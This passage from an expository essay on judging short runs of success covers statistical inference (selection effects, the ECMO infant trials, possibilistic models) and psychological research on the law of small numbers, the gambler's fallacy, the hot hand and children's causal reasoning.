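The values of f(0) to f(4) are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Continuing to f(100) and dividing by 2¹⁰⁰ gives a probability of 0.19 that 100 tosses contain no run of five heads, so the probability of at least one such run is 0.81. For 20 tosses, the probability of a run is 0.25.

Selection among people has a similar effect. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin five times, about 31 will get five heads. With 22 people, the chance that at least one will get five heads is just over 50%.

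A Bayesian allows for selection by replacing the probability of the run with the probability of hearing about it. The next table assumes that a friend tells the onlooker only that the guesser got five in a row, and would have said nothing otherwise. If the guesser never misses, the friend is certain to have a run to report.

| How the friend found the run | Probability of the report if she guesses blindly | Bayes factor for "always" |
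|---|---|---|
| Watched five rounds chosen in advance | 0.031 | 32 |
| Watched 20 rounds and looked for a run | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Watched 100 rounds and looked for a run | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| Watched until a run turned up | 1 | 1 |

Under the likelihood principle, a friend who hands over the complete record can stop whenever he likes without affecting the inference, because the onlooker will see the misses. If he hands over only the best five rounds, he has supplied different data, with a different likelihood.

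Selecting a player for her perfect score distorts conclusions about her less than selecting which of her rounds to count. Suppose one player in 1,000 never misses and the rest guess blindly. Among 1,000 players, we would expect one perfect score from the infallible player and about 31 from lucky guessers, so a player chosen for her perfect score has about a 3% chance of being infallible. An ordinary update from a prior of 1 in 1,000 with a Bayes factor of 32 gives the same answer, because the prior already allows for the number of lucky players. But a perfect score somewhere in the group is almost no evidence that the group contains an infallible player, because a group of that size would almost certainly produce a perfect score by luck.

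A frequentist usually handles the same problem with a stricter threshold. Dividing 0.05 by the number of players limits the chance of one or more false alarms in the whole group to 5%. With 1,000 players the threshold is 0.00005, and a player needs 15 straight successes to meet it.

### Eleven infants out of eleven

Statisticians have argued for decades about plans, priors and chance rates in connection with a trial in which all eleven infants given a new treatment survived. The treatment, extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), pumps blood out of the body, through an artificial lung and back. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes the trial, which took place at the University of Michigan. The newborns' lungs were failing, and by the trial's criteria they had at least an 80% chance of dying. In earlier work without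 a control group, 28 of 40 dying infants of similar weight had survived with ECMO.

The researchers wanted a randomized trial but were reluctant to withhold a treatment that might save lives. They chose a "randomized play-the-winner" design, which works like drawing balls from an urn:

1. The urn starts with one ECMO ball and one ball for conventional treatment.
2. For each infant, a random draw decides the treatment, and the ball goes back.
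3. If the infant survives, a ball for the same treatment goes in. If the infant dies, a ball for the other treatment goes in.
4. Once ten balls of one kind have gone in, the draws end and later infants receive the better treatment.

The first infant received ECMO and survived, which left two ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The second had a one-in-three chance of conventional treatment, received it and died, which raised the odds of ECMO to three to one. The next eight draws all assigned ECMO, and all eight infants survived. Randomization then ended, and two more infants received ECMO and survived. In total, all eleven infants who received ECMO survived, and the one who received conventional treatment died.

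Bartlett and colleagues concluded that ECMO improves survival, but the p-value depends heavily on the analysis. *On Inferences from Wei Biased Coin Design for Clinical-Trials* (Begg, 1990) discusses five p-values for the same twelve infants. Each is a probability calculated on the assumption that the treatment did not affect which infants lived. The first two come from an analysis by L. J. Wei, who helped invent the design.

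| p-value | Assumed method of allocation | Event whose probability it is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Complete randomization | Wei's figure for an analysis that ignores the urn |
| 0.051 | Urn | All eleven survivors receive ECMO |
| 0.083 | Complete randomization | The only control infant is the one who dies |
| 0.28 | Urn | The same, with the death equally likely at any point in the order |
| 0.62 | Urn | The same, with the death fixed as the second outcome |

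The figure of 0.083 is one in twelve. The last figure is much higher because, among possible trials that end with a single control, the control is usually the infant who died. When a control infant dies, the urn gains an ECMO ball and still holds only one conventional ball, so later infants will probably all receive ECMO. If the same infant had died on ECMO, the urn would have gained a second conventional ball, and more control infants would probably have followed.

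Wei's calculation also treats all twelve assignments as random, although the last two were not. With ten randomized infants, the same reasoning gives 0.064. Begg took the discrepancies as a reason to avoid both such designs and small samples in important medical trials. According to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020), critics of adaptive allocation still use the Michigan trial as a key example. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that starting with two or three pairs of balls would have been better, which would probably have produced more than one control.

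A Bayesian can ignore the urn because the assignment probabilities depended only on earlier results and cancel from the Bayes factor. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, give the two survival rates independent uniform priors and find a probability of 90/91, or 0.989, that ECMO is better. They call the direction of this conclusion robust, but independent smooth priors rule out equal survival rates. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) allows for them. If "no difference" starts with a probability of one half, the data favor a difference by a factor of only 6.5, and the probability that ECMO is better falls to 0.86.

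The trial's main weakness was that one control infant could not establish the chance rate, which here is the survival rate under conventional treatment. If that rate is one in five, eleven straight survivals have a probability of about 1 in 50 million without any benefit from ECMO. If it is three in five, the probability is 1 in 276. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, notes that the control infant was the most severely ill in the trial, and cites another hospital that reported 15 survivors out of 15 with a modified form of conventional treatment.

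Ware and a colleague also objected that the design had a false-positive rate of 50%. It always selects one treatment as the winner, so if the treatments were equally good, it would select the new one half the time. The statistician Donald Berry replied, in a comment published with Ware's paper, that this rate averages over results that did not occur and would be the same whatever the data. He thought that the trial and the historical records together were already ample evidence for ECMO, and that assigning more infants to conventional treatment was unethical.

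Ware and his colleagues in Boston ran a second trial from 1986 to 1988. At their two hospitals, 11 of 13 severely ill infants had died in 1982 and 1983, so they too expected about 20% to survive with conventional treatment. They randomized infants in balanced blocks until four in one group had died, then gave all later infants the other treatment. When randomization ended, all nine infants on ECMO had survived, but so had six of the ten on conventional treatment. The next 20 infants all received ECMO, and 19 survived.

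The expected survival rate was 20%, but the actual rate was 60%. Ware acknowledges that one likely reason is that he and his colleagues had searched the old records for a subgroup with high mortality. This is another form of selecting runs, and it had exaggerated the contrast that made ECMO look certain to work.

The p-value for the 19 randomized infants was 0.054. A standard trial with ten infants in each group would have included one more on ECMO, and if that infant had survived, the p-value would have been 0.043. Ware's Bayesian analysis depended less on such details. He gave equal prior probabilities to ECMO being better than, equal to or worse than conventional treatment. With a uniform prior on the survival rate under conventional treatment, the data raised the probability that ECMO was better to 0.89. With a prior centered on the historical rate of 20%, the data raised it to 0.996.

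A much larger British trial mostly settled the question. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) reports that 30 of 93 infants allocated to ECMO died, either in hospital or after discharge, compared with 54 of 92 allocated to conventional care. The relative risk of death was 0.55 (p = 0.0005), and the organizers stopped recruiting early because ECMO's advantage was clear.

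The Michigan researchers were therefore right that ECMO saves lives, but survival was less common than their unbroken run suggested. Eight more infants received ECMO in Michigan after the trial and all survived, bringing the run to 19. From this run, Bartlett and colleagues calculated a lower 99% confidence limit of 78.5% (the nineteenth root of 0.01). In the British trial, 68% of the infants allocated to ECMO survived. *Follow-up of newborns treated with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* reports 77% survival among more than 18,700 newborns treated worldwide for respiratory problems.

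Both figures are below the limit. That limit allowed only for chance among infants like those in Michigan, treated by the same team. The British trial recruited infants from 55 hospitals, and its ECMO group included the 16% who never received ECMO. The success rate also depends on how success is defined, since three of the eleven Michigan survivors died later, one of them at 18 months of age after having a brain hemorrhage during treatment.

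### Possibility instead of probability

The prior-free estimates that usually fall between Laplace's and Jeffreys's come from Martin and colleagues. Their "possibilistic inferential model" is an attempt to keep the frequentist guarantee and still say how well each hypothesis stands after the data. It gives each success rate a possibility between 0 and 1, and these numbers do not have to add up to 1. For five successes the calculation has three steps:

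1. For any result and any rate p, divide the result's likelihood at p by its likelihood at the rate that fits it best. For five successes the best rate is 1, so this relative likelihood is p⁵.
2. Find all the results, from zero to five successes, whose relative likelihood at p is no higher than that of the observed result.
3. Add up their probabilities at p. The sum is the possibility of p.

At p = 1/2, zero successes is the only other result that fits as badly as five. Each has a probability of 1/32, so the possibility is 0.0625, the same as the two-sided p-value. At p = 0.9, only four successes fit better than five, so the possibility is the probability of any result other than four, which is 0.67.

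| Success rate | Possibility after five successes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 |
| 0.924 to 1 | 1 |

Martin and colleagues write that after n successes every rate from (n − 1)/n to 1 is fully possible, which would be 0.8 to 1 after five. But their formula gives the narrower range in the table, and this formula agrees with their worked example of ten successes, in which rates between 0.7 and 0.9 have a possibility of at most 0.42.

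The possibility of a broader hypothesis is the highest possibility of any rate within it. Its support is 1 minus the possibility of its opposite. "She does better than chance" has a possibility of 1 and support of 0.94. "She always succeeds" and "her rate is below 1" each have a possibility of 1 and support of 0. On this account, five successes are good evidence against luck but give no evidence about whether she can ever miss.

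Whatever the true success rate is, there is at most a 5% chance that its possibility comes out at 0.05 or less. The rates with a possibility above 0.05 therefore form a 95% confidence set. After five straight successes, this set runs from 0.5, the success rate of blind guessing, to 1.

Martin and colleagues argue that Bayesian probabilities can create false confidence, because many small probabilities can add up to strong belief in something false. Under a uniform prior, for example, the claim "her rate is below 1" has probability 1 even if she cannot miss. The possibilistic method gives this claim no support. But a Bayesian can also avoid the mistake by putting a point mass on a rate of exactly 1, and can then calculate how probable that rate is after five successes.

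The advantage over the Bayesian answer is also small in predicting the sixth round. The possibilistic estimate is about 0.88, compared with 0.857 under Laplace's rule. Martin and colleagues consider the possibilistic estimate superior because it requires no invented prior knowledge. It does require choosing how to penalize errors, and they use squared error.

Possibilities are p-values, so they depend on the plan for when to stop. After five successes and a miss, the possibility of blind guessing differs depending on whether the guesser planned to play six rounds or to stop at her first miss. Martin and colleagues accept this violation of the likelihood principle in exchange for a reliable and efficient method, and they refer to an extension for cases in which nobody knows the plan. Most runs in everyday life happen without a plan, so the extension would be useful for them.

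They also say the method is safe from Popper's argument about rival causes. The kettle and an accomplice both remain fully possible, which is consistent but doesn't help the onlooker choose between them.

The larger difficulty is that the method starts from complete ignorance. After five correct answers each, it assigns the music expert and the drunken friend calling coin tosses the same possibility for any given success rate, although almost everyone knows enough to tell them apart. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that this ignorance is unrealistic and describe work on adding partial prior knowledge. An onlooker using that version would again have to decide how credible foresight was before the first toss.

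## How people judge short runs

Most people judge five straight successes without calculating a posterior probability or a confidence limit. Psychologists have found two seemingly opposite errors in how people judge such runs. People tend to expect a streak to end when they know that chance produced it, and to draw too strong a conclusion from so few results when they don't know what produced it.

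### The law of small numbers

In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a belief that could explain both errors. According to the law of large numbers, a theorem of probability, the proportion of successes in a very large sample will almost certainly be close to the underlying rate. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people expect the same of small samples, and jokingly called this expectation the law of small numbers.

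Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 84 professional psychologists about research decisions. They described an experiment on 20 people with a significant result, 2.23 standard errors from zero, and asked how likely it was that a second group of only 10 people would give a significant result by itself in a one-sided test. The median answer was 0.85, but the correct answer is slightly below one half. If the true effect is as large as the one observed, ten people should give an average result of about 2.23/√2, or 1.58 standard errors, which is just below the 1.645 that a one-sided test requires.

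The economist Matthew Rabin describes another demonstration in *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (2000). People learn that the average IQ of eighth graders in a city is 100 and that the first child in a random sample of 50 scored 150, and they estimate the average for the whole sample. The other 49 children should average 100, so the correct estimate is 101. In a 1984 study, 13 of 22 people answered 100 and only three answered 101. For 100 to be right, the other children would have to average about 99, as if to make up for the first.

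Another question concerns two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15. Which has more days in a year when over 60% of the babies are boys? The smaller hospital should have about 55 such days and the larger one about 25, because the share of boys varies more in small samples. Only 22% of the undergraduates who answered chose the smaller hospital, and 56% thought the numbers would be about the same.

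Tversky and Kahneman thought that experience would not correct the belief. They argued that when a small sample gives an unexpected result, a believer "finds a causal 'explanation' for any discrepancy", and so never learns how much results can vary by chance alone.

### Confidence after five heads in five

Dale Griffin and Tversky measured how much sample size affects people's confidence. Their study appeared in 1992 and again in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (2002). The figures here come from a draft in Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990). Sixteen Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. For each of 12 samples, they estimated the probability that the coin favored heads. The student with the most accurate answers would win $20.

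If a coin lands on one side 60% of the time and is equally likely to favor heads or tails, each head multiplies the odds that it favors heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A head and a tail cancel out, so only the difference between the two totals matters. Five heads and no tails give odds of 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, a probability of 0.88. Nineteen heads and 14 tails give the same probability.

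| Heads | Tails | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.925 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 11 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.645 |
| 19 | 14 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The students were somewhat too confident about five heads in five. Their median answer implied odds of about 12 to 1, which would take six heads to justify. They were much further from the correct answer for the larger samples. Their median answer for 19 heads and 14 tails was 0.60, which a single head would justify.

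Griffin and Tversky call the proportion of heads the strength of the evidence and the sample size its weight. Bayes's rule gives the two equal importance in this problem, but strength influenced the students' answers nearly six times as much as weight did. This explained why Ward Edwards had found people too cautious when he showed them large samples with moderate proportions, while Tversky and Kahneman had found them too confident about small samples. An unbroken run has the highest possible strength at any length, so people are most likely to be overconfident when the run is short.

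The draft also describes experiments on the prior and on the alternative hypothesis. In the experiment on the prior, 40 students saw the results of ten spins of a coin and learned how common coins that favored heads were. When one coin in ten favored heads, eight heads raised the probability that this coin did to 0.55, but the students' median answer was 0.80. When nine in ten favored heads, five heads and five tails left the probability at 0.90, but the median answer was 0.60. The students used the prior but gave it less than half as much weight as the sample.

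In the second study, 50 students judged the probability that a coin belonged to a type that lands heads 60% of the time, given ten heads in 12 spins. When the only other type was fair, the correct answer was 0.80 and the median answer was 0.85. When the other type landed heads only 25% of the time, the evidence was more than 400 times as strong and the correct answer was 0.999, but the median answer rose only to 0.90. The students seem to have judged how well the sample fitted the 60% type and paid little attention to how well it fitted the alternative. Someone who judges five straight successes this way will be nearly as impressed when the chance rate is 0.9 as when it is 0.5.

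### How one belief can produce both errors

Rabin turned the law of small numbers into a mathematical model. He assumes that a person reasons correctly, except that she thinks of results as balls drawn from an urn and not put back. The urn holds N balls, and the share of winning balls equals the success rate. To keep the model simple, Rabin refills the urn after every two draws. The smaller N is, the more strongly the person believes in the law of small numbers.

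Suppose N is 4 and she knows that a financial analyst has a good year half the time. The urn starts with two balls for good years and two for bad ones. After one good year, only one of the three remaining balls is for a good year, so she puts the chance of a second good year at 1/3. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a streak of independent results makes a different result more likely.

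Now suppose she does not know how skilled the analyst is and thinks the success rate is equally likely to be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The table compares her reasoning with that of someone who knows that the years are independent.

| Probability | Correct | Believer with N = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two good years, if the rate is 1/4 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Two good years, if the rate is 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Two good years, if the rate is 3/4 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
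| Rate is 3/4, after two good years | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Next year is good, after one good year | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Next year is good, after two good years | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The believer underestimates the chance of two good years whatever the analyst's success rate, but she underestimates it least when the rate is highest, so after seeing two good years she is too sure that the analyst is skilled. She therefore underestimates the chance of another success after one good year and overestimates it after two. Rabin suggests that this could help explain why investors seem to react too little to a company's latest results and too much to a longer series of them.

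With the same urn in mind, the believer underestimates the chance of getting five straight successes by luck. For a success rate of one half, she gives the run a likelihood of 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/2, or 1/72, instead of 1/32. She would therefore think the run favors "always" over luck by a factor of 72, when the correct factor is 32.

She can also see differences in skill that do not exist. Suppose that every analyst has a success rate of one half and that she looks at two years of results from very many analysts. A quarter of them will have had two good years and a quarter two bad ones, but she expects only a sixth of average analysts to have each of these records. If she still allows only the three rates above, the only mixture that fits these results is half skilled analysts, half unskilled ones and no average ones. Rabin calls this "fictitious variation" and notes that it could lead people to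 pay for illusory expertise.

### Evidence for the gambler's fallacy

*Belief in Mean Reversion and the Law of Small Numbers* (Noor and Payró, 2026) cites a casino study in which more than 65% of roulette players bet against a color that had just come up five times in a row. This mistake costs them nothing, since both colors are equally likely. Other studies have found a similar bias in decisions that matter more, including those of US asylum judges. In a field experiment, loan officers were more likely to reject an application after accepting the previous one.

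People also avoid streaks when they try to imitate chance. Rabin combines two experiments in which people made up 150 coin tosses or card draws. They repeated the last result 46% of the time after it had occurred once, 38% after two in a row, and 30% after three or more.

Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, paid people for accurate estimates of how often streaks continued in real sets of simulated coin flips. On average, participants put the chance of heads at 44% to 50% for the first flip, at about 40% after five straight heads and at 32% to 37% after nine. Participants differed widely. Fewer than half seem to have believed in the gambler's fallacy, although it was far more common than the opposite error.

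Participants also gave answers that no single theory of how the coin behaves could produce. If a tail is twice as likely as a head after nine heads, then nine heads followed by a tail must be twice as common as ten heads. Participants surely thought each of the nine other ways to get exactly one tail was at least as common as that one, so exactly nine heads in ten flips should be at least 20 times as common as ten heads. When asked directly about these totals, they said nine heads was only about ten times as common, which is correct.

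Noor and Payró offer a different formal account, in which people believe that the running proportion of heads tends to return to the coin's true rate. One example is an urn that starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". Each ball drawn goes back with an extra ball of the opposite kind. After five heads, the urn holds one heads ball and six tails balls, so the chance of a sixth head is 1/7. Laplace's rule, which matches an urn that gains a ball of the same kind after each draw, gives 6/7 instead. The example exaggerates the effect, since it puts the chance of heads after nine heads at 1/11, far below what Benjamin and colleagues found.

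However long she watches, a believer in mean reversion never rules out the true rate, whereas a believer in Rabin's model can become certain of a false one. With N = 4, the urn for a skilled analyst holds only one bad year, so two bad years from the same urn would convince her that the analyst is not skilled. Two good years from the same urn would likewise convince her that the analyst is not unskilled. An analyst with a true rate of 3/4 will eventually produce both, and the believer will conclude that the rate is one half.

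Neither model fits all the evidence. Benjamin and colleagues told participants that five flips chosen at random from a set of 1,000 or a million had landed heads, then asked how likely another randomly chosen flip was to be heads. The average answer was again about 40%, although the flips were usually too far apart for a local tendency to balance out to have much effect. The models also fail to explain why knowing how later flips had landed did not noticeably affect predictions about earlier ones.

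### Devices, people and markets

A streak does not always lead people to expect a change. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, tested whether people's predictions after a streak depend on what they think produced it. In six experiments, participants saw sequences of eight results and predicted the ninth. Some thought they were seeing red and blue balls from a bingo cage, others the rises and falls of an analyst's portfolio, and others those of a company's stock price. The sequences of interest ended in streaks of two to seven identical results.

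Earlier comparisons had usually been between a device whose rate was familiar, such as a coin, and a person whose rate was unclear. Rao and Hastie gave the same information about the rate for the cage, the analyst and the stock. In one experiment they gave no information about the rate, and 144 participants estimated the probability that the streak would continue. For streaks of three or more, the average estimate was above 50% for all three sources and rose with the streak's length. Estimates for the cage were about ten percentage points lower than those for the stock.

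Participants leaned towards predicting a reversal only when the source was the bingo cage and they knew each color came up half the time. This tendency was stronger when they had to choose a color than when they gave a probability. They had already answered questions to show they understood that each ball went back into the cage before the next draw.

Expecting a streak to continue is reasonable when the success rate is unknown, as Laplace's rule implies. That expectation is harder to justify for an analyst whose rate is fixed at one half, though participants may have doubted that a person's rate would stay fixed. Rao and Hastie think Rabin's model explains the overall pattern best, because in that model uncertainty about the rate makes people expect a repetition instead of a reversal.

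People seem to learn the gambler's fallacy. According to the research that Rao and Hastie review, very young children expect streaks to continue. Children begin to expect reversals in elementary school, and this expectation is most common among college students.

### The hot hand

Basketball players and fans believe in the hot hand, the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky compared this belief with shooting records and concluded that it was false. Kahneman later called the belief a "massive and widespread cognitive illusion".

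*Surprised by the Gambler's and Hot Hand Fallacies* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2016) describes the most controlled of the 1985 tests by Gilovich and his colleagues. Twenty-six players from Cornell University's teams each took 100 shots from a fixed distance, with no defenders. For each player, the researchers compared the proportion of hits after a streak of hits with the proportion after a streak of misses, using streaks of one, two and three. They found no significant difference for 25 of the 26 players.

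Miller and Sanjurjo discovered that this comparison is biased against finding a hot hand. Three tosses of a fair coin show why. Someone writes down the result of every toss that immediately follows a head, then calculates the proportion of heads among those results.

| Sequence | Tosses right after a head | Heads among them | Proportion of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
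| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The eight sequences are equally likely, and six of them give a proportion. The average of the six is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1)/6, or 5/12, not 1/2.

The tosses are still independent. Across all the sequences, eight tosses come right after a head, and four of them are heads. The average of the proportions is lower because each sequence counts equally, however many tosses after a head it contains. Sequences in which heads cluster contain more of these tosses, so each one counts for less. For example, the two heads after heads in HHH together count only as much as the one tail after a head in HTH.

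The bias gets smaller in longer sequences but larger with longer streaks. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the expected proportion of heads after five heads in a row is 0.35. A player with a constant success rate should therefore seem to shoot worse after a streak of hits than after a streak of misses. If players shoot about equally well after both, that suggests success does make them more likely to succeed.

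Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the Cornell data in two ways, and both gave strong evidence of a sizeable hot hand. They found the same when they corrected other controlled studies. In games, players had seemed to shoot slightly worse after several hits, which may have been because opponents guard a successful player more closely. The drop disappears once researchers allow even roughly for defense and shot difficulty.

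The corrected data show that the hot hand exists, but not that fans judge it accurately. Gilovich and his colleagues also asked the Cornell players to bet on shots, and reported that the bets did no better than chance. But Miller and Sanjurjo found that the bets did significantly better than chance. They caution that people could still overestimate how much a streak of hits improves a player's chances.

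The same bias could keep the gambler's fallacy alive. If a sequence of n tosses contains n₁ heads, the expected proportion of heads among the tosses right after a head is

(n₁ − 1)/(n − 1)

This is also the chance of drawing a head after removing one head from an urn with n₁ heads and n − n₁ tails. A believer in Rabin's model thinks of tosses this way. A person who watches many short sequences and weights them equally will find that streaks seem to end more often than they continue. She would discover her mistake if she gave more weight to sequences with more relevant tosses.

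Miller and Sanjurjo illustrate this with a lottery ticket. A fair coin is tossed four times, and the ticket pays $10 if more than half of the tosses right after a head are heads, and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or no toss follows a head, the coin is tossed four more times. The ticket is worth $4, not the $5 it seems to be worth, because four of the 16 possible sequences win and six lose.

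### Could the gambler's fallacy be rational?

The philosopher Kevin Dorst has argued that a person who reasons perfectly could commit the gambler's fallacy while learning how a process works. His argument has three steps:

1. The learner knows that two results are equally common in the long run, but not whether the process is steady, switchy or sticky. In a steady process the results are independent. In a switchy one, a streak becomes more likely to end as it grows, and in a sticky one it becomes more likely to continue.
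2. Her prediction after a streak is an average of what the three hypotheses imply, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. If she thinks switchy more probable than sticky, she will expect the streak to end.
3. If the process is in fact steady, learners who start out undecided will, on average, lose confidence in sticky faster than in switchy. Until they have enough data to settle on steady, they will expect streaks to end.

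The third step is surprising, because switchy and sticky look like opposites. A small example shows how it can happen. Suppose that after two or more identical results, the chance of a change is 3/4 if the process is switchy and 1/4 if it is sticky. Otherwise, it is one half. Four tosses that begin with heads can go in eight ways:

- HHTT, HHTH and HTTH each favor switchy over sticky by 3 to 1.
- HTTT favors sticky by 3 to 1, and HHHH favors it by 9 to 1.
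- HHHT, HTHH and HTHT favor neither.

More learners come to favor switchy than sticky, but some of those who favor sticky favor it strongly. If every learner starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one third, the average probability after four tosses is 0.338 for switchy and 0.326 for sticky. This difference is tiny, but Dorst's simulations used stronger tendencies and 50 results. His simulated learners at first expected a streak to end, but if it grew long enough, they expected it to continue. Some experiments have found the same pattern in people.

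The result depends on the tendency building up over a streak. If a single head were enough to change the chance of another head to 1/4 (switchy) or 3/4 (sticky), the two processes would be exact mirror images, and outcomes from a steady process would on average favor neither.

Critics also deny that Dorst's learners commit a fallacy. If switchy, sticky and steady processes were equally common, the learners' predictions would be the best possible. They seem biased only because he tests them on steady processes alone. This is right, but it is compatible with Dorst's main point, that the behavior need not come from bad reasoning. A more serious difficulty is that the gambler's fallacy usually means expecting a change in a process that people know to be independent, such as tossing a coin. Someone who knows the tosses are independent should give almost no weight to the possibility that the process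 is switchy or sticky.

Dorst replies that most processes in daily life are less transparent than a coin, so people may carry over a habit that usually serves them well. He adds that even coin tosses are not quite independent, because a coin is slightly more likely to land on the side that faced up before the toss. If the thrower turns the coin over between tosses, heads becomes slightly less likely after heads. But this bias is tiny on average, and even the most biased thrower in the study by Bartoš and colleagues got the same side only about 60% of the time. A 40% chance of a sixth head would be about right only if the thrower was that biased and turned the coin over every time. Even then, the chance would be the same after one head as after five.

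The inconsistent answers that Benjamin and colleagues collected are also a problem for Dorst's argument. Limited experience could lead a rational person to a false theory of how coins behave, but that person's answers should still be consistent with it. The argument is more convincing for the stock market or a stranger's skill, where people have good reason to be unsure whether the results are independent.

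### Recent studies of people and machines

People do better when they only have to choose between two hypotheses. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed experiments in which 382 people saw balls drawn from one of two cages. The participants knew the mix of colors in each cage and the prior probability of each cage. Most were asked which cage the balls came from, and the rest were asked how probable one of the cages was. Their efficiency, which is their chance of choosing the right cage divided by the chance that perfect reasoning would give, averaged more than 96%.

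This result is compatible with the large errors that Griffin and Tversky found. A student who gives a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.88 still chooses the right side of the coin. Heads was the better choice in all 12 of their cases, and the median answer was above one half each time, so the median student would have scored 100% for efficiency. The errors matter when someone has to decide how much to stake on a run, or whether five successes are enough to stop testing.

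Mu and colleagues gave the same problems to several versions of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 was 12% to 22% less efficient than people and often did not use the prior. GPT-4 was about as good as people, GPT-4o was slightly better, and o1, the newest model they tried, was close to 100% efficient.

*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proposes psychological theories, designs experiments to distinguish between them and runs those experiments online. In one set of experiments, 359 people saw pairs of coin-toss sequences and chose the one in each pair that looked more random. The system started with four theories from the literature and produced a new model of what people regard as random, which predicted the 23,104 choices better than any of the four.

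In the winning model, each person has an ideal rate of alternation between heads and tails. A sequence looks less random the further its alternation rate is from that ideal, the more its totals of heads and tails differ, and the longer its longest streak. An unbroken run looks less random on all three measures. People rarely chose a sequence of all heads or all tails as the more random one, even when the other sequence alternated very little.

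The model has 17 parameters for the group and six more for each person, while none of the original theories had more than seven. Some of the extra parameters describe how heavily each person weighs a long streak as evidence against randomness, which varied between participants. When the researchers removed parts of the model one at a time, some made little difference, but even the simplified version needed more parameters than any of the original theories. They compared the models on the same choices that the system had used to develop the winning model, so a test with new participants would be stronger evidence.

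## Whether people expect causes to be deterministic

Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues note in *Bayes and blickets* that people can infer a new causal relation from only a few observations. What they infer depends on what they already know. Someone who expects causes to work every time will draw a different conclusion from five straight successes than someone who expects them to work most of the time, even if both weigh the evidence correctly.

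Children seem to believe from early on that every event has a cause. When psychologists asked them why a jack-in-the-box had popped up by itself, they mentioned things like wires and remote controls, and none said it had just happened. This belief is easy to confuse with a stronger one, that a cause always produces its effect unless something interferes. Only the stronger belief favors the deterministic explanation of five successes over the high-rate one.

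### Preschoolers and a light that sometimes failed

Schulz, Sommerville and Gopnik (2005), in *Causal Determinism and Preschoolers' Causal Inferences*, tested whether young children hold the stronger belief. (A journal article by Schulz and Sommerville followed in 2006.) An experimenter showed 32 children, aged three to five, that sliding a switch made a box light up, but not when she took a metal ring off the box. With the ring back in place, a second adult pushed the switch eight times. The box lit up every time for half the children and only twice for the other half.

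The experimenter then opened her hand to show a small flashlight she had been hiding. She asked each child to stop the switch from working. The children knew that removing the ring would do this, and they had never seen the flashlight do anything. In a second experiment, 16 other children saw the light come on twice in eight pushes, but then learned that the switch worked only if someone pushed it all the way.

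| What the children saw | Used the flashlight | Removed the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Light came on 8 times in 8 | 2 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Light came on 2 times in 8 | 15 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| 2 times in 8, with incomplete pushes as a possible reason | 4 of 16 | 12 of 16 |

Schulz and colleagues conclude that the children explained the failures by a hidden cause that blocked the light, and guessed that this cause was the flashlight. When incomplete pushes could explain the failures, most children no longer needed a hidden cause.

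But these children had a reason to suspect interference even if they accepted that causes can fail by chance. With the ring in place, the switch had worked at least four times in a row for the experimenter, then only twice in eight pushes for the other adult. If six successes fell at random among 12 pushes, the first four pushes would all succeed only about 3% of the time. The children may have reacted to this change rather than to the irregularity.

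A third experiment, with 64 children, avoids this problem. Pressing a purple button seemed to turn a picture of a flower red, and pressing a green button seemed to turn a picture of a moon yellow. For some children, the moon then turned blue, and they had to say which button had caused it. If it was the green button, the same button had now had two different effects on the moon. More children chose the purple button, which nobody had tried on the moon. When the experimenter described the buttons as lights on a timer, more children chose green, which had come on with the moon before. This suggests that the children avoided irregular causes even though they accepted irregular associations.

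Buchanan and Sobel (2011), in *Children posit hidden causes to explain causal variability*, looked at what children expect after a failure. Pressing small lights seemed to make a big light come on, nine times out of nine for some children and six times out of nine for others. The experimenter then opened the back of the big light and flipped a switch with an audible click, and the next press failed. Among the 32 four-year-olds, those who had seen six successes were more likely to say that the light would work again than those who had seen nine, although success rates of six in ten and nine in ten would predict the reverse. The 32 three-year-olds showed no difference.

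Buchanan and Sobel explain this with a hidden inhibitor that blocks the light while it is active and tends to stay active or inactive for a while. With their settings, the chance that the next press works is about 0.40 after the mixed record and 0.18 after the perfect one. A Markov chain with no hidden variable can make exactly the same predictions. The click also suggests a simpler explanation. If a light has never failed and then fails right after someone tampers with it, the tampering probably broke it. A child could think this and still believe that some failures happen by chance.

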